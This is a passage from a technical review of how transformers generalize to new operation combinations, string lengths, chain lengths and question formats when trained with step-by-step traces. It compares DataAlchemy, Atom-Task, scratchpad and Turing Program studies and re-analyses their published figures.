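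The two answers agree whenever the first and third letters of the original string are the same, which happens in one string out of 26. If the model solves 6.66% of the questions properly and reverses instead of shifting in the other 93.34%, its answers should be correct in 6.66% + 93.34%/26 = 10.25% of cases, which is the reported figure. Writing F3 instead of F2 as the next operation gets one character wrong in a trace of 13, counting spaces and brackets. If this happens in 93.34% of traces, the average edit distance would be 0.9334/13 = 0.0718, which also matches the reported value.

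Judging again from the published numbers, the model seems to have shifted the letters correctly nearly every time and then written the operation that had always come next in training. This explanation fits the second row less well. Shifting after every reversal would give 3.8% correct answers by chance, but the model got 9.19%, so it must have used some other rule on some questions.

### Unfamiliar letters

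Zhao and colleagues also kept the operations fixed and changed the strings. In one test, the model saw familiar letters in a new order, such as BCDA after training on ABCD. In another, the test strings contained letters absent from the training strings. Exact match fell from 100% to 0% in both tests, for every operation they tried.

In one example, the training strings used only the letters A to M and the test strings only N to Z. The model had to apply F2 and then F1 (ROT-13) to NNNQ. The correct intermediate string is NNQN and the correct answer is AADA, but the model wrote AACE and then NNPR. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a return to the letters of the training strings. The first step is wrong, but ROT-13 turns AACE into NNPR, so the model performed the second step correctly on its mistaken intermediate string.

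ROT-13 and the position shift test different abilities when the letters are new. ROT-13 is a table of 26 substitutions, and a model that has seen only A to M in its input strings has no examples of what N should become. It might guess that the substitutions work in both directions, but nothing in the data requires this. A shift works the same way for any letter because it only changes positions. If a model fails to shift new letters, or to handle familiar letters in new places, that is therefore better evidence that it has tied the operation to the strings it saw in training.

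### Recovery after a few examples

A small amount of further training can repair the failure on new operation pairs. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models with a small share of examples from the missing condition, and accuracy rose quickly at a share of 0.015%, which is about 69 examples if the share is of all four-letter strings. The models needed fewer examples when the new pair was closer to the training pairs, and larger models recovered faster.

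Zhao and colleagues call such fine-tuning a patch, because it adds the new pair to what the model has seen and leaves other new pairs unsolved. That reasonably describes its practical limits, but 69 examples cannot cover 456,976 strings, so the model must have generalized to strings it had not seen with that pair. We would expect such a fast recovery if the model could already perform the operations and the examples only had to rule out a shortcut. The recovery is harder to explain when the operation itself is new, though a shift of four letters may be easy to learn. A useful next test would be to add examples of one missing pair and measure accuracy on another.

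Examples helped less with new strings. Accuracy recovered when the fine-tuning strings were within one or two edits of the test strings, but levelled off at a low value when they were three edits away. During this fine-tuning, the model sometimes learned to produce correct answers before correct traces, and sometimes the reverse.

### Operations that Atom-Task models had practised only alone

To test new combinations, Liang and colleagues used the training sets in which one operation appears only in one-step problems. The figures are averages of three runs.

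| Operation absent from training chains | Three steps, with traces | Five steps, with traces | Five steps, without traces | Nine steps, with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.5% | 97.1% | 30.3% | 87.1% |
| Rotate | 96.5% | 91.9% | 35.6% | 80.1% |
| Deduplicate | 97.9% | 93.3% | 16.9% | 76.7% |
| Substitute | 96.8% | 90.7% | 21.4% | 70.7% |
| Duplicate | 93.6% | 84.8% | 17.2% | 66.7% |

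Nine-step accuracies of 66.7% and 87.1% would correspond to per-step accuracies of 95.6% and 98.5% if every step were equally hard. The longest chains also exceed the training length, so part of the decline is unrelated to the absent operation.

This test is harder than DataAlchemy's in one respect. Zhao and colleagues' models had practised each operation in both positions of a two-step chain, whereas the Qwen3-4B models had never seen the absent operation chained with any other. They had also practised it less than the other operations. If the one-step problems cover the five operations evenly, about 800 of the 7,800 training steps use it, compared with about 1,750 for each of the others.

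Duplicate may be the hardest case because it is the only operation that lengthens a string. If the training chains leave it out, no string grows during training chains, so a nine-step test with two Duplicate steps can contain strings much longer than any in those chains.

Liang and colleagues do not state that every test chain includes the absent operation. If they drew operations evenly, about 51% of three-step chains and about 13% of nine-step chains would lack it. This makes the three-step scores hard to interpret. But even if the models solved every nine-step chain without the operation, their accuracy on the other nine-step chains would be at least 62% for Duplicate and 85% for Reverse, so the main result still holds.

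Deliberate errors in the training traces did not reduce seven-step accuracy. When Liang and colleagues altered or deleted parts of up to 20% of the training steps in the set without Substitute chains, accuracy was between 85% and 87%, compared with 84% after training on clean traces.

### From thirty compositions to thousands

The success on Atom-Task might depend on Qwen3-4B's pretraining. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by training small transformers from scratch, on strings of six symbols from a vocabulary of ten. Most of the functions applied to these strings were substitution tables, which replace each symbol with another, as ROT-13 does.

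Each question listed five functions to apply to a string in order. Each position had its own group of four functions and could also hold the identity function, which leaves the string unchanged, so there were 5⁵ = 3,125 possible compositions. In the step-by-step format, the model wrote the string after every function.

Models trained on between 30 and 100 randomly chosen compositions applied nearly all 3,125 almost perfectly. Accuracy was averaged over the six symbols of the final string, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match. Random guessing would score 10%. Ramesh and colleagues report that stricter measures gave the same overall pattern, with one exception described below.

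DataAlchemy's shortcut of predicting the next function from the previous one would fail on these training sets. In a set of 30 random compositions, each function appears about six times, and about four different options follow it at the next position, so the model has to read the instruction. In DataAlchemy's test that leaves F1, F1 out of training, exactly one operation follows F1.

Ramesh and colleagues examined how a one-layer model internally applied a composition of functions. At each step, the attention layer, which moves information between positions, focused on the token for the current function and on the symbol to be changed. The next layer applied the function. The model is meant to learn this stepwise procedure from the trace, and it works for any combination of known functions.

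The same training examples did not lead every architecture to a general procedure. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time without attention, were trained on 50 compositions in the step-by-step format. Those that reached at least 99% on these compositions scored only 14% to 29% on new ones, so they had done something close to memorizing the examples.

Models generalized to most compositions only when the training examples combined at least three functions. Models trained only on single functions did not generalize to the full set and did especially poorly on compositions of four or five functions. Training on compositions of exactly two functions was not enough either. It led to high accuracy in guided generation but low accuracy in free generation, the only case where the measures disagreed.

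The order of the functions mattered too. Ramesh and colleagues tested compositions in which functions appeared outside their usual positions, which raises the number of possibilities to 21⁵, or about 4.1 million. Models trained only on the usual order failed on these compositions. Adding 100 compositions in other orders to the training data helped models partly succeed, but none of the training sets tested led them to fully generalize.

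They then trained models to give the final string directly. These models failed on new compositions even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125. They also failed with only two substitution tables, after training on 500 of the 625 possible pairs. The likely reason, as with the two-hop failures, is that without a trace the network needs copies of the same function in several layers.

The one exception was pairs that combined a substitution table with a function that rearranged positions. Direct models trained on 250 of these pairs generalized to all 625. Ramesh and colleagues suspect this works because one function changes the symbols and the other changes only their positions. F1 and F2 in DataAlchemy differ in the same way, so operations of these two types are not inherently hard to combine.

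Such successes should be interpreted carefully, because different instructions can have the same effect. In one of Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, the same functions were available at every position, and the 3,125 instructions produced only 1,365 distinct functions. A model tested on a new instruction can therefore have already trained on an equivalent one. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) examines this problem, called composition equivalence, and concludes that many positive results for models without written steps may be artifacts of benchmark design. The step-by-step results with different functions at each position are less likely to be affected.

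*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that variety played a similar role in training without traces. Goddard and colleagues gave transformers example pairs of inputs and outputs from a linear function and had them predict the next output. Each function corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space. They drew the training functions from a cap around one fixed direction and varied the cap's width.

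Models trained on caps reaching less than about 120° from the centre did well only on functions inside or near the cap. Models trained on wider caps did equally well in every direction, including those they had never trained on. An estimator that made the best possible use of the training distribution would always choose a function inside the cap, so these models learned something broader than their training data required. With few examples in the prompt, the models trained on narrower caps were more accurate on functions from their own cap than least squares, the standard general method.

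### What could account for the difference

The table compares the trace-trained models on new combinations. For Atom-Task, the count of training combinations is the largest number possible given the size of the training set.

| Experiment | Starting point | Distinct combinations in training | Single operations in training | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT and LLaMA designs | Random weights | 3 | No | 0.01% |
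| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Instruct | Pretrained | 3 | No | 0.01% |
| Zhao and colleagues, LLaMA3-8B | Pretrained | 3 | No | 8.52% |
| Ramesh and colleagues, single functions | Random weights | 0 | Yes | Fails on the full set |
| Ramesh and colleagues, random compositions | Random weights | 30–100 | Rarely | Nearly perfect per symbol |
| Liang and colleagues, one-step problems | Pretrained | 0 | Yes | 91.8% on three steps |
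| Liang and colleagues, one operation absent from chains | Pretrained | Up to 464 | Yes | 93.6–99.5% on three steps |

Pretraining alone cannot explain the gap between the two test beds, because a fine-tuned Qwen3 model failed on DataAlchemy while a smaller one succeeded on Atom-Task. Pretraining isn't necessary for success either, since Ramesh and colleagues' small models succeeded after starting from random weights.

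Pretraining may still matter when the training data contain no combinations. After training only on one-step problems, Qwen3-4B solved 91.8% of three-step problems and 22.3% of nine-step problems. Ramesh and colleagues' models, trained from random weights on single functions, did not learn to combine them. A worked example, apparently included in the test prompt, may also have helped Qwen3-4B. For models trained on three-step problems, removing the example made almost no difference on three-step tests but lowered seven-step accuracy from 88.9% to 82.5%. A model that has never trained on a chain might depend more on the example.

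The number of different combinations in training fits the results better than the amount of practice with single operations, at least for models that start from random weights. Training on three combinations led to failure, while training on 30 or more led to success. Ramesh and colleagues' models succeeded with little single-operation practice and failed when they had nothing else. A model can fit three pairs of operations without always using the second instruction, but this is much harder with dozens of varied chains.

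The amount of fine-tuning is another possible cause. Qwen3-14B-Instruct processed about 200 times as many sequences as Qwen3-4B, all of them built from three pairs. Longer training on so few pairs may have replaced a general ability with a rule that works only for those pairs. The two studies also differ in model size, prompt wording and how familiar the operations are.

An experiment with DataAlchemy's existing operations could separate these explanations. F1, F2 and F3 form nine ordered pairs, but the published tests with F3 used only F2 and F3. The experiment would train a model on eight of the nine pairs, keeping the network and the number of training sequences unchanged. The model would see at least two different operations after each first operation, so it could no longer rely on one always following another. If accuracy on the ninth pair remained near zero, a lack of this variety would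 not explain the 0.01% result. If accuracy rose, that result would be mostly a consequence of training on only three pairs.

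## Longer inputs and longer chains of steps

Test problems can differ from training problems in input length, number of steps, or both. The larger problems in *Faith and Fate* had longer inputs and required more steps, whereas DataAlchemy tests the two changes separately.

### Why length causes errors

Transformers usually rely on a positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence. In the simplest version, the network learns a separate set of numbers for each position. If no training sequence has more than 17 tokens, the network never learns the numbers for position 18, so its output there depends on untrained values.

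Copying can also go wrong. Most steps in a trace repeat the previous string with a small change, so the model has to keep finding its place in that string. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) describes one way a transformer can do this. It searches the source for the last few tokens it wrote, then writes the token that follows them. This works only if those tokens occur once in the source. If the model has just copied αβ from αβγαβδ, for example, the next letter could be γ or δ. Longer strings contain more of these repeats. An alphabet of six letters has only 36 ordered pairs, so any string of more than 37 letters must contain some pair twice.

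A model must also learn when to stop. If every training trace has two steps, the rules "stop when no operations are left" and "stop after two steps" fit the data equally well. Finally, a longer chain has more steps at which the model can make a mistake, even if it has learned the right procedure.

### Strings of other lengths in DataAlchemy

Zhao and colleagues trained models only on four-letter strings and tested them on strings of two to six letters, keeping everything else the same. Exact match was 100% at four letters and 0% at every other length, for both traces and answers.

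The edit distances show that these outputs were far from random. The table gives each distance as a share of the longer string's length. The last column, which is not from Zhao and colleagues, shows the distance we would expect if every answer had four letters and no other mistake.

| Letters in the string | Exact match | Reported edit distance of the answers | Expected if answers always have four letters |
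|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0% | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0% | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0% | 0.334 | 0.333 |

The match is close at every length. The models seem to have written four letters nearly every time, and their answers were almost entirely correct apart from the missing or extra letters.

A published example suggests why. The model was asked to apply F1 and then F2 to IGLLQ. The correct intermediate string is VTYYD and the correct answer is TYYDV, but the model wrote TYY as the intermediate string and TYYV as the answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it kept to the length of its training strings. We can add that TYYV is the correct answer for IGLL, the first four letters of the input.

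The missing letter in the trace also has a simple explanation. If each letter, operation and marker is one token, every training sequence has the same 17 places. The string takes places 1 to 4, the operations 5 and 6, the marker that opens the trace 7, the intermediate string 8 to 11, the remaining operation 12, the answer marker 13, and the answer 14 to 17. A fifth letter pushes the trace marker into place 8, which held the first letter of the intermediate string in training. A model that continues from place 9 as it did in training would write the last three letters of VTYY, then F2, the answer marker and TYYV, which is what the model wrote.

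The average scores also fit this account. A five-letter trace that lacks two letters and their spaces has lost 4 of its 15 characters, which gives an edit distance of 0.267, the reported value. For six-letter strings, the same reasoning predicts 0.471 for the trace, close to the reported 0.482. The account is an inference from the published outputs, and examining the networks' internals could test it. If it is right, the models could apply both operations but had learned to do so at fixed places in the sequence, since their training data required nothing more flexible.

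Zhao and colleagues also varied how they prepared the training sequences. Padding every sequence to the maximum length with blank tokens did not help with new string lengths. Joining examples together and cutting the result into segments did help, although the models still did worse as the test length moved away from four. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider range of text lengths the model sees. Joined examples also start at different places in a segment, so the fixed-place rule no longer fits the training data. But every complete question still had a four-letter string. A more direct test would train on strings of three, four and six letters and test on five.

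### Fewer or more steps in DataAlchemy

Zhao and colleagues found equally severe failures when they changed the number of operations instead. After fine-tuning on two-step problems, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct both scored 100% on two-step problems and 0% on one-step problems. On three-step problems, LLaMA3-8B scored 0% and Qwen3-14B-Instruct scored 0.26%.

In one example, a model trained only on problems that apply F1 twice failed on an easier problem that applies it once. The model was given AABD and should have answered NNOQ. Instead, it wrote four stray letters, then NNOQ, then F1 as the operation still to be done, and finally AABD as its answer. Apart from the stray letters, this is a correct solution for applying F1 twice to AABD. The model produced the right string, then continued to the second step that every training example had.

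The prompt in this example also ended with the answer marker, which in training came only after a trace. The test therefore changed the format as well as the number of steps.

Three-step problems are difficult for a different reason. A two-step trace in DataAlchemy contains one intermediate string, and the answer always follows it. The model never sees one intermediate string lead to another, so its training data do not show that the process can repeat.

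Training on a mix of problems with different numbers of steps helped only with the numbers included. As Zhao and colleagues increased the share of one-step problems while keeping the amount of data constant, accuracy rose on one-step problems and fell on two-step problems. The model failed on either length when the mix left it out.

### Longer chains in Atom-Task

Models trained on Atom-Task handled chains of steps much longer than those in their training data. The accuracies below are averages of three runs, and each training set without traces contains the same problems as its counterpart with traces.

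| Training problems | Traces | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three and five steps | Yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| One step | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Three and five steps | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

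After training on three-step problems, the model with traces solved 79.3% of nine-step problems, while the model without traces solved 75.9% of three-step problems but only 5.1% of nine-step ones. As with two-hop questions, the model without traces has to do all its computation before it writes the first letter of its answer.

Training on more short chains also improved accuracy on long ones. Liang and colleagues trained a model on problems of at most three steps and tested it on seven-step problems. Its accuracy was 58.7% with 10% of the training data, 65.9% with 20%, 80.4% with 50% and 88.9% with the full set. Part of the shortfall on long chains therefore comes from operations that the model has not learned well enough.

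Practice in chaining operations has a separate benefit on longer problems. A model trained on the 10% set, which contains about 167 three-step problems (roughly 500 steps in total), had almost the same three-step accuracy as a model trained on 5,000 one-step problems (91.9% and 91.8%). On seven-step problems, the model trained on chains scored 58.7% and the model trained on single steps scored 36.3%.

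These results contrast sharply with the near-zero scores in DataAlchemy. Three-step traces contain at least two examples of a further step following an intermediate result, and Duplicate and Deduplicate vary the string length, which makes fixed positions unreliable cues. Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned much more briefly and apparently included a worked example in the prompt. They did not test chains shorter than those in training, so their results do not show whether a model trained on three steps would stop correctly after one.

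### Errors per step increase with the length of the chain

After three-step training, the Atom-Task model solves 99.33% of three-step problems but only 79.3% of nine-step problems. If it were equally reliable at every step, it would solve about 98.0% of nine-step problems. With *q* as the chance of getting one step right, *q*³ = 0.9933, so nine steps would succeed with probability *q*⁹ = 0.9933³ ≈ 0.980.

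| Steps in the test | Observed accuracy | Accuracy predicted from three steps | Error per step implied by the observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.22% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 98.9% | 0.87% |
| 7 | 88.9% | 98.4% | 1.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 98.0% | 2.5% |

The error rate per step is more than ten times as high in nine-step chains as in three-step chains. Chance variation in the three-step score cannot explain this difference. If the error rate per step were constant, 79.3% accuracy at nine steps would imply about 92.6% at three steps, or roughly eleven times as many mistakes as the model made on three-step chains.

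The other training sets lead to the same conclusion. After training on one-step chains, the implied error per step rises from 2.8% in three-step chains to 15.4% in nine-step chains. After training on three-step and five-step chains, it rises from 0.4% in five-step chains to 1.1% in nine-step chains. Including some longer chains in training therefore makes the rise much smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

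One likely cause is that Duplicate makes the strings grow too. Suppose each step is equally likely to use any of the five operations, and Deduplicate returns a string to roughly its original length. The average length then grows by 20% of the original length per step, to 1.6 times the original after three steps and 2.8 times after nine.

Longer chains produce very long strings much more often. Under the same assumptions, the string reaches at least eight times its original length at some point in about 15% of nine-step chains, compared with 0.8% of three-step chains. A training set of 1,666 three-step problems would contain about 13 such cases. Repeated doubling also produces long runs of the same letter, where a model can lose its place while copying. Since the model failed on 20.7% of nine-step problems, long strings could account for a large part of the decline. Liang and colleagues do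 not report accuracy by string length, so this is an estimate.

The list of remaining operations is also longer than in training. A model trained on three-step problems has never seen a list of more than three operations, but the first six steps of a nine-step chain all start with a longer list. Unfamiliar lists should cause mistakes near the start of a chain, while long strings should cause them later, so recording the first wrong step in each failed trace would help to distinguish the two explanations.

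Zhao and colleagues describe the effect of length with a bell-shaped curve:

accuracy at length *L* = accuracy at the trained length × exp(−(*L* − *L*_train)² / 2σ²).

Here σ measures how quickly accuracy falls, and the experimenter chooses it to fit the results. Zhao and colleagues present the curve as a modelling assumption with only a heuristic derivation. The Atom-Task scores after three-step training fit it fairly well with σ between 7 and 9 steps. Fitting the DataAlchemy scores requires σ below about a quarter of a letter, because accuracy drops from 100% to zero when the string changes by one letter. The curve can describe both gradual decline and immediate collapse, so it does not predict which will occur.

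Liang and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the number of steps on ordinary mathematics problems. They fine-tuned two models on 30,000 worked solutions chosen because their step counts differed from those typical of the GSM8K school problems. Qwen2.5-3B scored 79.5% on GSM8K, compared with 79.2% after training on a random selection. Llama2-7B scored 36.6%, compared with 39.1%. This is mild evidence that the number of steps in training matters little for such problems. However, the selection could include solutions longer or shorter than usual, and both models had probably encountered school mathematics during pretraining.

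### Scratchpads and their early limits

In 2021, before these test beds existed, Nye and colleagues trained language models to write the intermediate steps of a calculation in what they called a scratchpad. According to Hou and colleagues, this worked well on problems like those in training, including predicting the output of computer programs, but led to only modest improvements on longer arithmetic problems.

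Hou and colleagues list a 2022 paper by Anil and colleagues among several that found no significant gain in length generalization from scratchpad training. One task in the 2022 paper was parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2022 paper's methods generalized on parity to strings roughly 10 bits longer than those in training.

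Abbe and colleagues showed that an ordinary scratchpad can fail even when the input stays the same length. They gave a model a graph with 24 nodes arranged in either one loop or two, and asked whether two of the nodes were connected. The scratchpad followed the edges from the first node until it reached the second or came back to the start. This always took 6 steps in training and 12 in the test. The number of nodes and edges did not change, so the test questions contained no new positions.

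The model quickly reached perfect accuracy on the training distribution but failed on the 12-step problems. Longer input could not have caused this failure, and Abbe and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the number of steps, much as the DataAlchemy models appear to have done.

### Making every step look like a training step

Abbe and colleagues' solution is the inductive scratchpad. It applies to any task in which one rule, *g*, can calculate each state from the question *Q* and the state before it:

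*s*₁ = *g*(*Q*, nothing), *s*₂ = *g*(*Q*, *s*₁), …, *s*_k = *g*(*Q*, *s*_{k−1}).

In an ordinary scratchpad, the model can attend to every earlier state while writing the next one. The inductive version blocks attention to all of them except the latest, and renumbers positions so that this state always appears to come directly after the question. Both changes apply in training and in use. The model therefore receives step 12 in the same form as step 2, and cannot use the number of steps already written to decide when to stop. With these changes, the model generalized from 6 steps to 12 on the graph task.

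Renumbering the states does not solve the problem of longer questions. For parity, Abbe and colleagues inserted random spaces between the bits, which presumably gave the model practice with positions that longer inputs fill. Models trained on up to 30 bits then generalized to 50 or 55, depending on the random seed. The same technique extended addition from 10 digits to 18. Another format writes the sum less naturally, adding random tokens to the input and shifting both numbers along after each digit. It extended addition from 4 digits to 26.

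These methods need a task that divides neatly into states and a format designed by someone who already knows the algorithm. They would be easy to try on Atom-Task because its trace already contains the full state at every step. The older lines currently remain visible. If hiding them reduced the rise in errors per step, the build-up of old text would be part of the cause.

### Copying a tape with small changes

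Hou and colleagues base their traces on the Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. In their format, called a Turing Program, each step copies the whole tape from the previous step with a few small changes. Since a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm, this format can in principle represent any algorithm.

For the sum 4324 + 139, the trace first marks the last digits, 4 and 9, adds them to get 13, and records a carry of 1 and a partial result of 3. The next line drops those two digits and marks 2 and 3, which make 6 with the carry, so the partial result becomes 63. The following lines extend it to 463 and then 4463. Each line contains the unused digits, the carry and the partial result, so the model never needs to look further back than the previous line.

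The traces alone were not enough, so Hou and colleagues combined them with a positional encoding called Hard-ALiBi. A transformer has several attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. With Hard-ALiBi, some heads can use only the nearest few tokens, while others can use all earlier tokens but receive no information about position. No part of the network depends on a token's absolute position, so a longer sequence contains no untrained positions. The two kinds of head also suit the copying method described earlier, which involves reading the last few tokens written and finding the same tokens elsewhere.

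Hou and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on problems of up to 50 digits or examples, with these results:

| Task | Longest training problem | Test problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97.1% |
| Multiplying by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 96.8% |
| Fitting a line by gradient descent | 50 examples | 80 examples | Over 95% |

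The first three rows require every digit to be right, while gradient descent, a method that adjusts an estimate after each example, allows small rounding errors. In *Faith and Fate*, GPT-3 failed on products larger than those in its training data. The multiplication results here, however, show that transformers can multiply longer numbers than they were trained on with suitable traces and a suitable positional encoding, at least when one of the numbers has a fixed length.

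The addition result also shows how low the error rate can be. A 100-digit sum takes about 100 lines. If every line is equally reliable, 98% accuracy on the whole sum means about 0.02% of lines contain an error. At the 2.5% error rate per step implied by Atom-Task's nine-step chains, a model would complete 100 lines correctly about 8% of the time. However, Hou and colleagues trained their model for 200,000 steps on addition alone, while Liang and colleagues lightly fine-tuned a general model on a few thousand strings.

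Handling inputs twice as long as those in training is still far from learning an algorithm that works at any length. Accuracy on longer sums varied widely between training runs, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results worsen soon after inputs exceed the training length. They also tested the more general claim on ten randomly generated Turing machines. The models predicted the next state almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training, but this test covered only one step at a time, so it does not show that a model could run an unfamiliar machine from start to finish.

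Hou and colleagues' theoretical result has a similar restriction. They prove that a program that transformers can implement can simulate a Turing machine for a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*, provided that no sequence of *n* tokens appears twice on the tape. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The condition also excludes many ordinary inputs. The number 1,000,000, for example, repeats the sequence 000, so copying it by matching three tokens could fail.

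### Training on the model's own longer solutions

Another approach leaves the transformer and its positional encoding unchanged and gradually increases the difficulty of the training problems. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) applies this approach to arithmetic, mazes and string manipulation. A model first trains on short problems with correct solutions. It then solves slightly harder problems, and its solutions that pass a filter become training data for the next round. After repeated rounds, the model can solve problems far longer than any it was given correct solutions for. The paper reports that the model can improve exponentially over these rounds and that pretrained models progress faster.

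By the time the model reaches 50-digit problems, it has trained on many that are nearly as long, so each new round increases the length only slightly. This is different from solving long problems after training only on short ones. Reward-based training also uses solutions the model writes itself, but it usually relies on an outside check of the answer.

Without such a check, mistakes can accumulate over successive rounds, because the model learns from its own wrong solutions, makes more mistakes on the next set of problems, and learns from those too. The paper calls this an error avalanche and uses two filters to prevent it, one based on solution length and the other on majority voting. If three attempts are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

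Voting cannot remove a mistake that every attempt shares. On five-letter strings, the DataAlchemy models wrote four-letter answers almost every time, so a vote would have selected a wrong answer. A length filter could have rejected these answers, but it would have left no correct solutions to train on. The method therefore needs a model that already solves some slightly longer problems. The Atom-Task model trained on three steps meets this condition, with 95.7% accuracy on five steps, but the DataAlchemy models trained on a single length do not.

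## Changes to the format of the question

Zhao and colleagues tested format shifts by adding noise to questions that their models otherwise answered perfectly, and accuracy fell sharply. However, much of the noise also changed the problem or removed information needed to solve it. Other researchers have changed the format without changing the problem, by renaming commands or retelling the problem as a different story.

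### Noise in DataAlchemy questions

Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens, or mixed all three, at noise levels from 5% to 30%. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. Insertion usually caused the largest drop, and deletion and replacement had smaller effects of about the same size. They explain that an inserted token is new to the model and also disrupts its processing of all later tokens. Deletion moves the later tokens without adding an unfamiliar one, and replacement does the reverse. If the models work at fixed places in the sequence, as their errors on five-letter strings suggest, an extra token among four letters should cause the same problem as a fifth letter.

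Noise in the letters and operation tokens hurt performance more than noise elsewhere, perhaps partly because a question contains few other tokens. If each token changes with a probability equal to the noise level, 5% noise alters at least one of four letters in about 19% of questions, but a single marker in only 5%.

The two fine-tuned models had the following exact-match scores. The last column is calculated from the noise level and does not come from Zhao and colleagues.

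| Noise level | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B-Instruct | Share of 11-token questions with no altered token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 32.3% | 10.0% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 17.7% | 5.1% | 31.4% |
| 15% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 4.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| 25% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| 30% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Zhao and colleagues take the smooth decline as evidence that accuracy depends on how far a question is from the training data. But accuracy would also decline smoothly if a model failed on every altered question. If noise alters each of *n* tokens independently with probability *p*, the share of questions left intact is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls smoothly as *p* increases.

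At noise levels of 5% and above, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy is between 55% and 57% of the value in the last column. That column assumes 11 tokens per question, a number chosen to fit the scores. A question has only about seven items, but a pretrained model may split an operation name into several tokens. Qwen3-14B-Instruct's scores follow a similar curve, with 12 or 13 tokens per question and a multiplier of about 19%. The decline above 5% noise could therefore come almost entirely from the falling number of intact questions.

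This doesn't explain the first drop. If the same curves continued down to zero noise, LLaMA3-8B would score about 57% and Qwen3-14B-Instruct about 19%, but both score 100%. Something besides the number of altered tokens seems to lower accuracy as soon as there is any noise. One guess is a change in spacing that affects every noisy question.

The models' ranking also depends on the measure. At 5% noise, LLaMA3-8B has the higher exact match, but Qwen3-14B-Instruct has the lower edit distance (0.22 compared with 0.41), so its wrong outputs are closer to the correct ones. LLaMA3-8B's reported BLEU score of 0.04 is hard to reconcile with its exact match. If 32.3% of its outputs are perfect and each scores 1, the average cannot be below 0.32. A BLEU score calculated over all outputs together could be lower, but judging by the edit distance, the wrong outputs don't seem bad enough to explain such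 a low score.

### When noise changes the problem

A fair format test must keep the problem solvable and its answer unchanged, apart from any stated renaming. The table applies this standard to the question APPL, F1, F2, whose answer is CCYN. The last two rows are possible tests that DataAlchemy does not include.

| Change | New question | Correct answer | Effect on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
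| Letter deleted | APL, F1, F2 | CYN | Different string |
| Operation deleted | APPL, F1 | NCCY | One step instead of two |
| Operation replaced by noise | APPL, F1, (noise) | Cannot be determined | Missing information |
| Noise inserted | A P (noise) P L, F1, F2 | CCYN, if the solver should ignore noise | None, given that rule |
| Fields reordered | F1, F2, APPL | CCYN | None |
| Operations renamed, with a key | APPL, G1, G2, where G1 means F1 and G2 means F2 | CCYN | None |

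The last row needs the key because a new operation name without a definition is an unknown operation. Likewise, unfamiliar letters test the format only if the training data show how the operation should treat them.

When part of the question is deleted, the published examples count the answer to the altered question as correct. In one, a model trained on two operations receives AAAT with F1 alone. Zhao and colleagues count NNNG as correct, the result of applying F1 once, but the model writes NGNGY. This is the same test as the one-step question described earlier, AABD with F1, and both prompts end with the answer marker. Deleting an operation reduces the number of steps and deleting a letter shortens the string, so the deletion tests mostly measure the same failures as the length tests.

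Zhao and colleagues do not state which answer they count as correct after an insertion or replacement. If they use the original answer, replacement limits what even a perfect solver could achieve. With noise in the letters only, such a solver could read the unaltered letters and would have a 1 in 26 chance of guessing each missing one. It would get about 82% of four-letter questions right at 5% noise and 26% at 30% noise:

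((1 − *p*) + *p*/26)⁴.

If the correct answer instead keeps the noise token in the string, the model has to apply ROT-13 to that token, and its training data contains no examples of this.

Insertion is the best evidence that the models depend on the format, because it leaves the original question complete but lowers accuracy the most. However, the models trained only on clean letter strings had no reason to learn that some tokens should be ignored. The fine-tuned models' failure is more surprising, because they had probably encountered many errors in ordinary text. Their long fine-tuning on clean questions may have weakened whatever tolerance they had for such errors.

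The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes noise tokens as "minor tweaks in input format". That reasonably describes an inserted token, but not a missing operation. The DataAlchemy results show that the models handle damaged questions badly, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the models could solve an intact problem in a new format.

A simple way to make the noise tests more informative would be to compare each output with the answers to both the original and the altered question. After an insertion, a match with the original answer would mean that the model had ignored the noise. After a deletion, it would suggest that the model had filled in the missing part from patterns learned in training.

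### The same problem in a different story

Adding irrelevant sentences leaves the problem itself unchanged as long as a careful reader can tell that they do not affect the answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a well-known earlier paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues, found that language models' accuracy dropped sharply when irrelevant clauses were added to problems, according to Zhao and colleagues. Because the models' training data were unknown, this result cannot show whether they had learned from one kind of wording or from many.

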